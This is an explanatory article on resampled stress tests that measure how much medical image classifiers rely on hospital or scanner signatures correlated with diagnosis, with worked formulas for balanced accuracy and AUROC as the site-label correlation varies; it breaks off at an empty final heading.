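# Resampled stress tests that vary the correlation between acquisition site and disease label

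## Why a hospital's mark on an image can stand in for a disease

A medical image classifier is a program that estimates whether a patient has a particular disease from an image such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a photograph of stained tissue. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their own rules from thousands of labelled examples. Those rules may rely on features unrelated to the disease. For example, if most of the ill patients in the examples went to one hospital, a network can make a fair guess at the diagnosis by detecting that hospital's images.

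A resampled stress test measures how much a trained classifier relies on this kind of clue. The tester resamples existing images to change how many come from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, without altering the images, and records how the classifier's performance changes.

### Training and testing a classifier

Developers begin with images labelled diseased or healthy. The labels may come from a radiologist's report, a biopsy or a laboratory test. The network turns each image into a score between 0 and 1, which is meaningless at first. Training compares the scores with the labels, one batch of images at a time, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) so that diseased images score higher and healthy ones lower. A typical network has millions of parameters, and training favours any rule that brings the scores closer to the labels, whether or not a doctor would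 accept it.

Developers hold some images back to test how well the trained network works. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) split its data in the usual way, with 70% of patients for training, 10% for tuning choices such as when to stop training, and 20% for the final test. The study kept all images of one patient in the same part, so that the network would not be tested on patients it had been trained on. Developers then treat performance on the test part as a forecast for future patients, but in this study the pooled model did worse at an outside hospital than on new patients from its own two hospitals.

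### The marks a site leaves

"Site" here means the hospital, department or scanner that produced an image. A site signature is any feature of the image that identifies the site but carries no information about the disease, such as noise, text markers or the manufacturer's processing. Some signatures are easy to see once someone looks. Zech and colleagues found that technicians at one institution placed a metal token in the corner of the X-ray field. At another, the emergency department's machines stored images with black and white reversed, while the wards used a different make. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images by hand.

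Deleting the obvious marks does not solve the problem, because the rest of the image can also identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital system, it was right for 99.95% and 99.98% of test images from the two largest sources, and most regions of an image were enough on their own. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank brain MRI scans to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks, too coarse to show much anatomy, and a simple classifier still told six sites apart with a score of 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same blocks gave a score of 0.33 for the patient's sex. That result comes from 331 people and a single split of the data, but it agrees with work on other kinds of image. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that the features of 11 networks could be used to identify which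 of four scanners had photographed a blood cell, with at least 0.990 accuracy. Even one scanner type can produce several signatures. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), one Beijing site made scans in three batches with identical machines and settings, yet the third batch formed its own cluster in the networks' embeddings.

In pathology the term has a wider meaning. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trace the signature to tissue fixation, staining and slide scanning, and also to differences between hospitals' patients. The narrower meaning, which excludes patient differences, is the useful one here because those differences, unlike differences in staining, may be medically relevant.

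None of this proves that a diagnostic model uses the signature. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that a model may not rely on a correlation in the data, and that finding scanner information in a network's features doesn't demonstrate reliance. Checking for reliance requires testing the diagnosis itself.

### Two hospitals, four groups

Suppose hospital A treats a disease and supplies 800 diseased and 200 healthy images, while hospital B mostly screens people without symptoms and supplies 200 diseased and 800 healthy images. Some real collections have a similar imbalance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses much the same invented pair of hospitals to explain a public set of breast cancer slides in which one hospital's images have a pink cast and the other's are more purple. A more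 extreme case arose in the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, which *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes as close to the worst case.

Site and diagnosis divide the 2,000 images into four groups: diseased at A, healthy at A, diseased at B, and healthy at B. The correlation between site and diagnosis is 0.6, measured by phi, which ranges from -1 to 1 for two yes-or-no variables. Because four in five images from A are diseased, a network can lower its training error by detecting A's site signature as well as by detecting signs of the disease. The network could therefore use A's signature as a shortcut, which is a feature that a model uses because it was correlated with the diagnosis in training, even though it is not a sign of the disease.

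If the developers split the images at random into a training half and a test half, the test half will hold about 400 diseased and 100 healthy images from A, and 100 diseased and 400 healthy images from B. Suppose a "site-only" classifier gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one, and labels high-scoring images as diseased. Four measures describe how it does on the test half.

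- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier calls diseased. Of the 500 diseased images, 400 come from A, so sensitivity is 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy. Of the 500 healthy images, 400 come from B, so specificity is also 0.80.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, again 0.80. Plain accuracy would mislead where a disease is rare: if 1 patient in 100 is ill, a program that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing.
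- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one. It needs no cut-off between high and low scores. In 64% of such pairs the diseased image is from A and the healthy one from B, and the order is right. In 32% both come from the same site and the scores tie, which counts as half. AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

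The site-only classifier has found no disease in any image, and on all four measures it looks like a moderately good diagnostic tool.

### Why a random split hides the shortcut

A random split divides each of the four groups about equally, so the test half carries the same correlation as the training half. Any help the network got from hospital A's signature in training is also available in the test. Adding images from the same two hospitals would only make the halves more alike. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, has the same problem. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the acquisition bias spreads equally over all the parts. Keeping each patient on one side of the split does not help either. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives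 on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little gives the example of a data set whose healthy subjects are all younger than its patients. A model can still use signs of ageing to tell the two groups apart.

The random split can also lead developers to choose the worse model. Suppose a "disease-only" classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 at both hospitals. A "mixed" classifier combines signs of disease with A's signature, so it tends to call images from A diseased. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.60 at A, and these figures are reversed at B. On the random test half, the mixed classifier reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.84, against 0.80 for the disease-only classifier. A developer who trusts this result will pick the mixed classifier, which misses four in ten ill patients at B.

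### External validation and its obstacles

The usual remedy is external validation, which means testing the model on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Images from a hospital C either lack the signatures of A and B or carry them in no useful relation to the diagnosis, so any accuracy that depended on those signatures should disappear. In the 2024 study by Ong Ly and colleagues, which covered X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and clinical notes, AUROC averaged 0.87 on held-out data from the training source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. They attribute the gap mainly to shortcuts, although other things change between hospitals too. Pooling training data did not eliminate the loss, as a model trained on two large X-ray collections together still lost 0.05 in AUROC on a third.

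How often developers test models on external data varies by field. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found an external test in 11 of 40 fracture-detection studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in 40 of 213 studies, and most of those 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a different year's edition of the same one. By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* counted external validation in 69 studies, about three quarters of its sample.

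The obstacles are mostly practical. Hospitals hold images of identifiable patients under privacy law, and *AI-driven pathology in esophageal cancer* calls systematic large-scale external validation unfeasible because of privacy clauses and intellectual property. Image collections are slow and expensive to build, and *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* notes that many are proprietary and expensive to buy. Labels also cost money. When the reference standard is a pathologist's finding, labeling requires a tissue sample from the patient, which *Chinese expert concern and consensus on applications of artificial intelligence* lists among the basic barriers in cancer imaging. Even with permission and funding, hospitals' computer systems may be incompatible.

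Even when an external test is possible, it gives a single number for the combined effect of every difference between the hospitals. Hospital C may have sicker patients, other machines and radiologists who apply the label more freely, so the developer cannot tell how much of a fall in AUROC came from the shortcut. If the shortcut also works at C, AUROC may not fall at all.

Researchers with data from several sites can instead keep each site's data within a single fold during cross-validation. Howard and colleagues did this for tumour slides, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.069 across 58 predicted features. But the procedure trains new models for each division of the sites, so it evaluates a training method more than the single finished model a hospital might buy.

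### The same images in a different mix

The resampled test uses the finished model and existing images from the same hospitals. Resampling means choosing which of those images enter a data set. A tester can build three test sets from the test half of the invented case. Keeping the mix as it is gives an aligned set, where the correlation between site and diagnosis is the same as in training. Drawing equal numbers from the four groups gives a balanced set, where the correlation is zero. Drawing mostly from the rare groups, healthy at A and diseased at B, gives an inverted set, where the correlation has the opposite sign. The images show the same anatomy in all three sets. If performance changes with the mix by more than chance would allow, the model treats the same disease differently at the two sites.

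| Test set | Diseased, A | Healthy, A | Diseased, B | Healthy, B | Site-only | Mixed | Disease-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Inverted | 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The last three columns give balanced accuracy. The mixed classifier scores highest on the aligned set. On the balanced set, it scores below the disease-only classifier, and the site-only classifier falls to chance. The share of ill patients does not by itself affect sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy or AUROC, so a change in these columns reflects the mix of sites among diseased patients and among healthy ones.

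Researchers used the idea before they applied it to hospitals. Varoquaux, in the 2017 collection with Little, describes a study that predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the image, so the researchers reported performance on a subset chosen to make age and movement uncorrelated. Terms still vary between papers. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, use "balanced" and "inverted" in the sense given here, but their "original" test set keeps the mix found in the public data. In their eye scans, the training images carried an artificial artefact tied to the diagnosis, but the original test set contains no artefact, so it is not an aligned set.

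### Attributes that behave like site, and some that do not

The same procedure works for any attribute that divides patients in two and shows in the image. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify such attributes. AUROC for sex was between 0.96 and 1.00 in three collections. In their own hospital's patients, it was 0.97 for a pacemaker and 0.91 for obesity. AUROC for age was 0.90 and 0.95 in the two large public collections but only 0.72 in the smaller hospital one. For race it was 0.66, which they suspected was partly due to race's correlation with other attributes. Later work by Gichoya and colleagues, which Rahbar cites, found that networks can recognise self-reported race in X-rays and CT scans, and that the confounders they measured did not explain this ability.

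The meaning of a poor result depends on how the attribute relates to the disease. Scanners do not cause pneumonia, so a model's reliance on scanner noise is always a defect. Reliance on the hospital is less clear-cut, since hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia nearly everywhere, and Jabbour and colleagues accept that a model may benefit from a relationship that holds across populations. A model that uses age will still do worse on a test set in which age and pneumonia are uncorrelated, and whether that is a defect is partly a clinical judgement. If "A" and "B" in the invented case stood for old and young, the mixed classifier would be using a real risk factor, but it would also miss four in ten of the young patients who are ill.

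Sex and race lie somewhere between, because their link with a diagnosis may reflect biology, access to care or merely who ended up in the data set. Treatment devices raise a different problem. Doctors treat pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, with a chest tube that is easily visible on an X-ray, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. Because tubes are associated with pneumothorax in every hospital, a model with this shortcut might pass external validation and then fail on untreated patients in the emergency department. A test set in which half of the patients with pneumothorax and half of those without it have a tube could expose the shortcut.

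## How the resampled test sets are built and how the curve is calculated

Every resampled test follows the same steps, whether the attribute is a chest tube, a scanner or a hospital. The steps below are for two sites, A and B.

1. Hold out patients, as in an ordinary split. The patient stays the unit in every later draw, so that ten scans of one person do not count as ten cases.
2. Count the diseased and healthy patients at each site, which gives the sizes of the four groups. Call the site where the disease was more common in training "A", so that a positive phi always means the same direction as in training.
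3. Fix the share of images that come from each site and the share that are diseased, and keep both the same in every test set. One half for each makes the arithmetic simplest.
4. Choose the target values of phi, for instance nine values from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.25.
5. Work out how many images each group must supply for each target, and draw that number at random from the group, taking no image twice.
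6. Run the unchanged model on the drawn images and calculate balanced accuracy, AUROC or both.
7. Repeat the draw many times and average the results at each phi. Plotted against phi, the averages form the performance curve, and its slope is the change in performance per unit of phi.

### Phi and the shares of the four groups

Phi compares the two groups that fit the correlation (diseased at A, healthy at B) with the two that break it:

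phi = (diseased A × healthy B − diseased B × healthy A) / √(all A × all B × all diseased × all healthy)

For the 2,000 images in the invented case, the numerator is 800 × 800 − 200 × 200 = 600,000. Each of the four totals is 1,000, so the denominator is 1,000,000 and phi is 0.6.

Step 5 runs this calculation backwards. Suppose that half of the images come from A and half are diseased. The diseased images from A and the healthy images from A then add up to half the set, and so do the diseased images from A and the diseased images from B. The set must therefore hold as many healthy images from A as diseased images from B. By the same reasoning, it holds as many diseased images from A as healthy images from B. If x is the share of the set that is diseased at A, and y the share that is diseased at B, then x + y = 1/2. The formula for phi becomes 4(x² − y²), which equals 2(x − y). Solving for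 x and y gives the shares of all four groups:

diseased at A = healthy at B = (1 + phi)/4

healthy at A = diseased at B = (1 − phi)/4

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) published these relationships, and the performance formulas that follow from them, in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of scanners that combine laser light with ultrasound.

The shares also limit the size of a test set. At a target phi of -0.6, healthy images from A must make up (1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.4 of the set. A has only 200 such images, so the set can hold at most 200/0.4 = 500 images. The table gives the largest possible set for five target values of phi.

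| Target phi | Diseased, A | Healthy, A | Diseased, B | Healthy, B | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| -0.6 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| -1 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 |

These figures assume that the developers trained the model on other images, so all 2,000 are available for testing. If half of the 2,000 were used for training, every figure would halve, and the inverted set would have 250 images, as in the invented case earlier. If all the sets on the curve are to be the same size, each can be only as large as the smallest, which here has 400 images, or a fifth of the collection.

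### Why the share of diseased cases must stay fixed

Dropping images from one group changes phi, but it can also change the prevalence (the share of diseased cases in the set), which directly affects some measures. For example, a classifier that ignores the site might have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 at both sites. If prevalence falls from 50% to 20% between the aligned set and the inverted one, its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Its precision, the share of cases classified as diseased that are diseased, falls from 0.75 to 0.43. A tester who plotted either measure against phi would see a slope and might attribute it to the site.

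Balanced accuracy and AUROC do not depend on prevalence in this way, but two points at the same phi can describe different mixes of site and label if their prevalence differs. With half of the images from A and half diseased, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of the diseased images and 25% of the healthy ones come from A. If only a fifth of the images are diseased, the same phi means that all of the diseased images and 37.5% of the healthy ones come from A.

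The same problem affects another common way to set the correlation. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) used collections of written comments and set kappa, the share of cases whose label and attribute match. It kept the matching cases fixed and changed the number of non-matching ones. When both margins (the share from each site and the share diseased) are one half, kappa is (1 + phi)/2, so a kappa of 0.8 corresponds to a phi of 0.6. With other margins, this formula may not hold. A set of 100 images with 10 diseased from A, 70 healthy from B and 10 in each of the other groups also has a kappa of 0.8, but its phi is only 0.375.

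### Subsampling, reweighting and exact calculation

The steps above describe subsampling, in which the tester draws actual test sets. This produces a list of images on which anyone can run any model and calculate any measure, but it leaves out most of the images. In the test half of the invented case, an inverted set contains only 25 of the 400 diseased images from A, and a second draw would pick a different 25 and give a slightly different result. Repeating the draw averages out this variation for the large groups but doesn't help with the rare ones, because every full-size inverted set contains the same 100 healthy images from A. The spread between draws therefore understates the real uncertainty.

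Reweighting keeps every image but gives some more weight than others. Each image's weight is its group's target share divided by its group's actual share. Diseased images from site A make up 40% of the test half, and healthy images from site A make up 10%. For a target phi of 0, each group should make up 25% of the test half, so the diseased images from site A get a weight of 0.625 and the healthy ones a weight of 2.5. For a target of -0.6, the weights are 0.25 and 4. Sensitivity is the weighted share of diseased images that the model classifies as diseased. For AUROC, each pair of a diseased and a healthy image is weighted by the product of their weights.

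*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) proves that this works on average when the target phi is 0, and the same steps hold for other targets. The proof assumes that images with a given diagnosis and attribute have the same distribution whatever the mix. A resampled test meets this condition because it uses the same images for each group throughout. The assumption may not hold when a developer uses the curve to forecast what would happen if the mix changed in practice. For example, if hospital A stopped treating the disease and began to screen healthy people, its diseased patients would probably have milder disease than before.

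The curve can be calculated exactly from the original test set alone. The tester measures the model once in each of the four groups and puts the results into a formula that gives performance at any phi. Bender and colleagues calculated their curves this way from a single balanced test set of 64 people, 16 in each group.

In the two-site case, subsampling, reweighting and exact calculation all lead to the same curve. Reweighting and exact calculation agree exactly because giving every image in a group the same weight is equivalent to weighting the group's average. Subsampling agrees with them on average because the expected sensitivity or specificity of a random draw from a group is that of the whole group. A tester who has the individual scores therefore gains little from drawing sets. Subsampling remains useful when a vendor will run the model but returns only summary results, or when the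 attribute is continuous, like age, and the patients do not fall into four groups. None of the methods adds information, so at a phi of -0.6 the result depends heavily on the 100 healthy images from A, which are 10% of the test half but carry 40% of the total weight.

### Balanced accuracy follows a straight line

To derive the formula, start with the diseased images. In a test set with equal margins, a share (1 + phi)/2 of them comes from A and the rest, (1 − phi)/2, from B. For the healthy images the two shares change places. Overall sensitivity and specificity are therefore mixtures of the figures at the two sites:

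sensitivity = (1 + phi)/2 × sensitivity at A + (1 − phi)/2 × sensitivity at B

specificity = (1 − phi)/2 × specificity at A + (1 + phi)/2 × specificity at B

Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two lines. Collecting the terms that contain phi gives

balanced accuracy = M + phi × (sensitivity gap − specificity gap)/4

where M is the mean of the four site figures and each gap is the value at A minus the value at B. The model's four results do not change with phi, so the performance curve is a straight line, and its slope is a quarter of the difference between the gaps.

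Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 at A and 0.70 at B, and a specificity of 0.60 at A and 0.90 at B. The mean of the four figures is 0.775. The sensitivity gap is 0.20 and the specificity gap is -0.30, so the slope is (0.20 + 0.30)/4 = 0.125, and

balanced accuracy = 0.775 + 0.125 × phi

The classifier's balanced accuracy is 0.85 on the aligned set, where phi is 0.6, 0.775 on the balanced set, and 0.70 on the inverted set. The ends of the line provide a check on the formula. At a phi of 1, all the diseased images come from A and all the healthy ones from B, so balanced accuracy is the mean of 0.90 and 0.90, which is 0.90. At a phi of -1, the sites are reversed, and it is the mean of 0.70 and 0.60, which is 0.65.

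The mixed classifier from the invented case has gaps of 0.30 and -0.30, so its slope is 0.15. The site-only classifier has gaps of 1 and -1, which give it a slope of 0.5, the steepest possible. Its balanced accuracy falls from 1 at a phi of 1 to 0 at a phi of -1.

The sensitivity and specificity gaps between the sites enter the formula with opposite signs, so equal gaps cancel. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.10 higher at site A because it has a better scanner, the line is flat. The line tilts when the model calls images from one site diseased more readily, so that sensitivity is higher and specificity lower at that site.

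### AUROC follows a curve

AUROC takes a little more work because it compares pairs of images, which may come from different sites. AUROC(A,B) is the probability that a random diseased image from site A gets a higher score than a random healthy image from site B. Two sites give four of these pairwise AUROCs, two within a site and two across sites. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) introduced the across-group version to study unfairness in risk scores, and showed that the overall AUROC is a weighted sum of the pairwise ones. The weight of AUROC(A,B) is the share of diseased cases that come from A multiplied by the share of healthy cases that come from B. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out all four terms for two groups.

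With equal margins, the shares are again (1 + phi)/2 and (1 − phi)/2, and the weights become the following.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Weight | At phi 0.6 | At phi 0 | At phi -0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (1 − phi²)/4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | B | (1 − phi²)/4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| A | B | (1 + phi)²/4 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| B | A | (1 − phi)²/4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

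Multiplying each pairwise AUROC by its weight and adding up gives a quadratic in phi:

AUROC = c + b × phi + a × phi²

Here c is the mean of the four pairwise AUROCs, b is half of AUROC(A,B) − AUROC(B,A), and a is a quarter of (the across-site sum minus the within-site sum). Bender and colleagues derived an equivalent formula by dividing the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve into strips, one for each pair of neighbouring decision thresholds, and adding them up. Each strip's height and width are both linear in phi, so the total area is quadratic.

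The curve is often nearly straight. Kallus and Zhou fitted a risk score to seven variables from the Framingham heart study, with sex as the attribute. Within each sex, AUROC was 0.768. A man who developed the disease outscored a healthy woman with probability 0.795, while a woman who developed it outscored a healthy man with probability 0.737. With men as "A", the formula gives an overall AUROC of 0.767 + 0.029 × phi − 0.001 × phi². This falls from 0.784 to 0.749 as phi goes from 0.6 to -0.6, a drop that a tester would miss by looking only at the within-sex figures.

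Because the curve bends, its slope depends on where the tester measures it. Comparing an aligned set with an inverted set of equal strength avoids this problem because the squared term cancels. The difference in AUROC is then phi × (AUROC(A,B) − AUROC(B,A)), which for the heart score is 0.6 × 0.058, or about 0.035. The average slope between the two sets is b, half the difference between the across-site AUROCs, however much the curve bends.

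For the site-only classifier, both within-site AUROCs are 0.5 because all scores within a site tie. AUROC(A,B) is 1 and AUROC(B,A) is 0. The formula therefore reduces to (1 + phi)/2, a straight line from 1 at a phi of 1 to 0 at a phi of −1. At a phi of 0.6 it gives 0.80, matching the direct count of pairs in the invented case.

A model can depend almost as heavily on the site and still give a bent curve. Suppose it scores every image from A above every image from B, but also ranks the patients within each site with an AUROC of 0.72. The curve still runs from 0 to 1, but it passes through 0.61 instead of 0.50 at a phi of 0. One network in the photoacoustic study had nearly this curve, but its balanced accuracy at a phi of 0 was 0.50, because balanced accuracy also depends on the decision threshold.

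### The decision threshold

The four site figures and the line depend on the threshold that turns scores into diagnoses. Suppose a developer raises the threshold of the classifier in the worked example. Sensitivity might fall to 0.75 at A and 0.50 at B, while specificity rises to 0.80 and 0.97. The slope is now (0.25 + 0.17)/4 = 0.105, although no score has changed. If the threshold is above every score, the classifier calls everybody healthy, so balanced accuracy is 0.50 at every phi and the slope is zero. A flat line is therefore a good result only if it is also well above 0.50, and it helps to report the AUROC curve next to it.

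The tester should use the threshold that the hospital will use, or choose one on separate tuning images, and keep it for the whole curve. Choosing the best threshold for each test set hides part of the loss. The resulting curve is never below the curve for any single threshold, so a model tuned on the aligned set appears to lose less on the inverted set than it would in practice. When a hospital's mix of patients changes, it can't choose a new best threshold unless somebody collects new labelled cases.

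### Sites of unequal size

In most real collections, one hospital supplies more images than the other, which limits the values phi can take. Suppose A supplies 80% of the images and half of all images are diseased. Phi is highest when every image from B is healthy. The set is then 50% diseased images from A, 30% healthy images from A and 20% healthy images from B, and phi is only 0.5. Phi is lowest, at -0.5, when every image from B is diseased.

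*On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* (Warrens, 2008), a review of such measures, gives the general limit. When group sizes are expressed as shares of the total, the numerator of phi cannot exceed the smaller of two products: A's share times the healthy share, and B's share times the diseased share. The upper and lower limits of phi need not be symmetrical. If A supplies 80% of the images and 20% of all images are diseased, phi can range from -1 to 0.25.

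With an 80:20 split between sites, even a training phi of 0.5 can mean that one hospital contributed no diseased patients or no healthy ones. Balanced accuracy still follows a straight line when the sites are unequal, provided the margins stay fixed, but its slope depends on those margins. For the classifier in the worked example, the 80:20 split gives 0.76 + 0.10 × phi instead of 0.775 + 0.125 × phi, although the model and its results at each site are the same.

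One remedy is to use a coefficient that can reach 1 at any margins. Warrens lists several, including Loevinger's H, which divides the numerator of phi by its largest possible value and is therefore equivalent to dividing a positive phi by its maximum. A simpler remedy is to calculate the curve for equal margins even though the collection has unequal ones. Exact calculation and reweighting allow this because they need only the results in each of the four groups, and the formulas above then apply unchanged. This fails only if a group has no images, and therefore no results.

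### More than two sites

For three or more sites, the usual substitute for phi is Cramér's V, which is 0 when the disease is equally common at every site and 1 when the site determines the diagnosis. With two diagnoses, V² is the average squared difference between each site's disease share and the overall disease share p, weighted by each site's share of the images and divided by p(1 − p). For three equally large sites with disease shares of 80%, 50% and 20%, V is 0.49. For two sites, V equals phi without its sign.

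V has no sign, so a plot of performance against V would put the aligned and inverted test sets at the same point. If the three sites had disease shares of 20%, 50% and 80% instead, V would still be 0.49, although the correlation would be the reverse of the one in training. One solution is to multiply each site's difference from the overall disease share by a number t, which runs from 1 (as in training) through 0 (balanced) to -1 (inverted). The sign of t then gives the direction of the correlation, and V its strength.

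Balanced accuracy is a straight line in t as long as the site shares and the prevalence stay fixed. When half of the images are diseased, each site affects the slope in proportion to the product of its size, its disease share minus 50%, and its sensitivity minus its specificity. If the three sites have sensitivities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and specificities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, balanced accuracy is 0.833 when t is 1 and 0.733 when t is -1. The second site has no effect on the slope because its disease share equals the overall share.

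The AUROC formula extends in the same way, since Kallus and Zhou's weighted sum holds for any number of groups. Three sites give nine pairwise AUROCs and ten sites give a hundred. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) recommends grouping them into within-cluster and between-cluster parts, because a model may rank patients well inside every cluster and still have a poor overall AUROC if its scores are not comparable across clusters. The between-site terms matter most for a test of site reliance. With many sites, some of these terms will be estimated from very few patients.

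## What a slope can and cannot show about a model

The slope of balanced accuracy depends only on the difference between the sensitivity gap and the specificity gap. Models that classify patients quite differently can therefore have the same slope, and a model that does not use the site can have a steep slope.

### Separation and the flat curve

A model satisfies separation if, among patients with the same true diagnosis, its scores have the same distribution at site A as at site B. Fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds. Under separation, both gaps are zero at every threshold, so the balanced accuracy line is flat. The AUROC curve is also flat, because all four pairwise AUROCs compare the same two score distributions, one for diseased patients and one for healthy patients. A slope too large to be due to chance therefore shows that the model violates separation.

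A model can have a flat curve and still perform worse at one site, because a rise in sensitivity can cancel an equal fall in specificity as phi changes. Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 at A and 0.70 at B. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80 at every phi, yet it misses 30% of diseased patients at B and only 10% at A. AUROC may not reveal the difference either. If the scores in each site-and-label group follow a bell curve of the same width, both across-site AUROCs are 0.90, and an aligned test set and an equally strong inverted one give the same result. The within-site AUROCs do differ, at about 0.97 for A and 0.77 for B. Testers should therefore report the results for each group next to the curve.

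### Slopes without a shortcut

A slope can come from differences between the hospitals' patients, even when the model ignores the site signature. For example, a model might detect 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones at either hospital. Hospital A is a referral centre where 80% of diseased patients are severely ill, against 20% at B, so sensitivity is 0.88 at A and 0.67 at B. The model also correctly classifies 90% of ordinary healthy patients, but only 60% of those with an old scar that resembles the disease. If 50% of A's healthy patients and 10% of B's have such a scar, specificity is 0.75 at A and 0.87 at B. The slope is then (0.21 + 0.12)/4, or about 0.08, and balanced accuracy falls by 0.10 as phi goes from 0.6 to -0.6.

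Both conditions are realistic. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that doctors send a skin lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious. If a hospital takes its labels from biopsies, its healthy controls will therefore be harder to tell from disease than those of a hospital that photographs ordinary moles. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give the example of places that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. They add that a network trained on such data will learn each place's scanner artefacts, because the same appearance means different things in different places. The patient mix can produce a slope by itself and also encourage a real shortcut.

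Differences in labelling have a similar effect. Suppose a model that ignores the site flags 95% of clear cases, 50% of borderline patients and 10% of clearly healthy ones. Hospital A labels only the clear cases as diseased, while B includes the borderline patients. If borderline patients make up a fifth of A's healthy group and a fifth of B's diseased group, sensitivity is 0.95 at A and 0.86 at B, specificity is 0.82 at A and 0.90 at B, and the slope is 0.04. If the hospitals exchange their rules, the slope becomes -0.04. This could cancel the slope from a shortcut of about the same size and leave a flat line.

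Label rules can differ unintentionally. Jones and colleagues describe a language program that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and works better in English than in Spanish. Testers who suspect this kind of problem can fix it by relabelling the images with one consistent policy, which Castro and colleagues call tedious and time-consuming. The performance curve alone can't identify the cause. Jones and colleagues pair each harmful source of dataset bias with a legitimate one that produces the same pattern in the data, and telling them apart requires knowing how the hospitals collected and labelled the images.

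### Shortcuts without a slope

A curve drawn for one attribute can miss a model's reliance on another. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin photographs from two clinics, one of which regularly included a ruler to track a lesion's growth. Suppose instead that both clinics included a ruler for 60% of cancers and 20% of harmless lesions, and that nobody recorded it. Resampling by clinic would leave those shares unchanged, apart from chance. A model that relies only on the ruler would have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80 at both clinics. Its line would be flat at 0.70, the average of the two, which is better than guessing even though the model uses no information about the lesion itself.

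When a recorded attribute is correlated with an unrecorded one, the tester may attribute a slope to the wrong one. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) analysed medical notes from Johns Hopkins, where the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Resampling a test set by sex or race would therefore also change the mix of specialties. If the data include the specialty, the tester can hold it constant while changing the correlation between sex and the label. However, each two-valued attribute held constant doubles the number of groups, and the smallest groups soon have too few patients.

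### A control model trained on balanced data

A developer can separate the model's part of the slope from the patients' part by training a control, a second network of the same design, on a resampled set in which site and diagnosis are uncorrelated. Because site doesn't help predict diagnosis in that set, the control is less likely to rely on the site signature. The developer then measures both networks' slopes on the same test images. In the referral example, a control that ignored the site would have a slope of about 0.08. If the original model's slope were 0.20, roughly 0.12 of it would come from the correlation in its training data.

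The comparison is fair only if the two networks are otherwise alike. The training half of the invented collection has 1,000 images but only 100 in each rare group, so a balanced training set has 400. The control might do worse because it was trained on fewer images. To check for this, the developer can train a third network on 400 images that keep the original phi of 0.6.

Even when training is balanced to a phi of 0, the site still helps to predict the label if the hospitals label borderline patients differently. The control may then learn a separate cut-off for each hospital, in which case its slope no longer isolates the effect of the labels. Balancing by clinic also doesn't break a link between rulers and cancer, so the control would learn that shortcut too. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't train a control, since it has neither the training data nor the model's design.

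### When a stable model is the right aim

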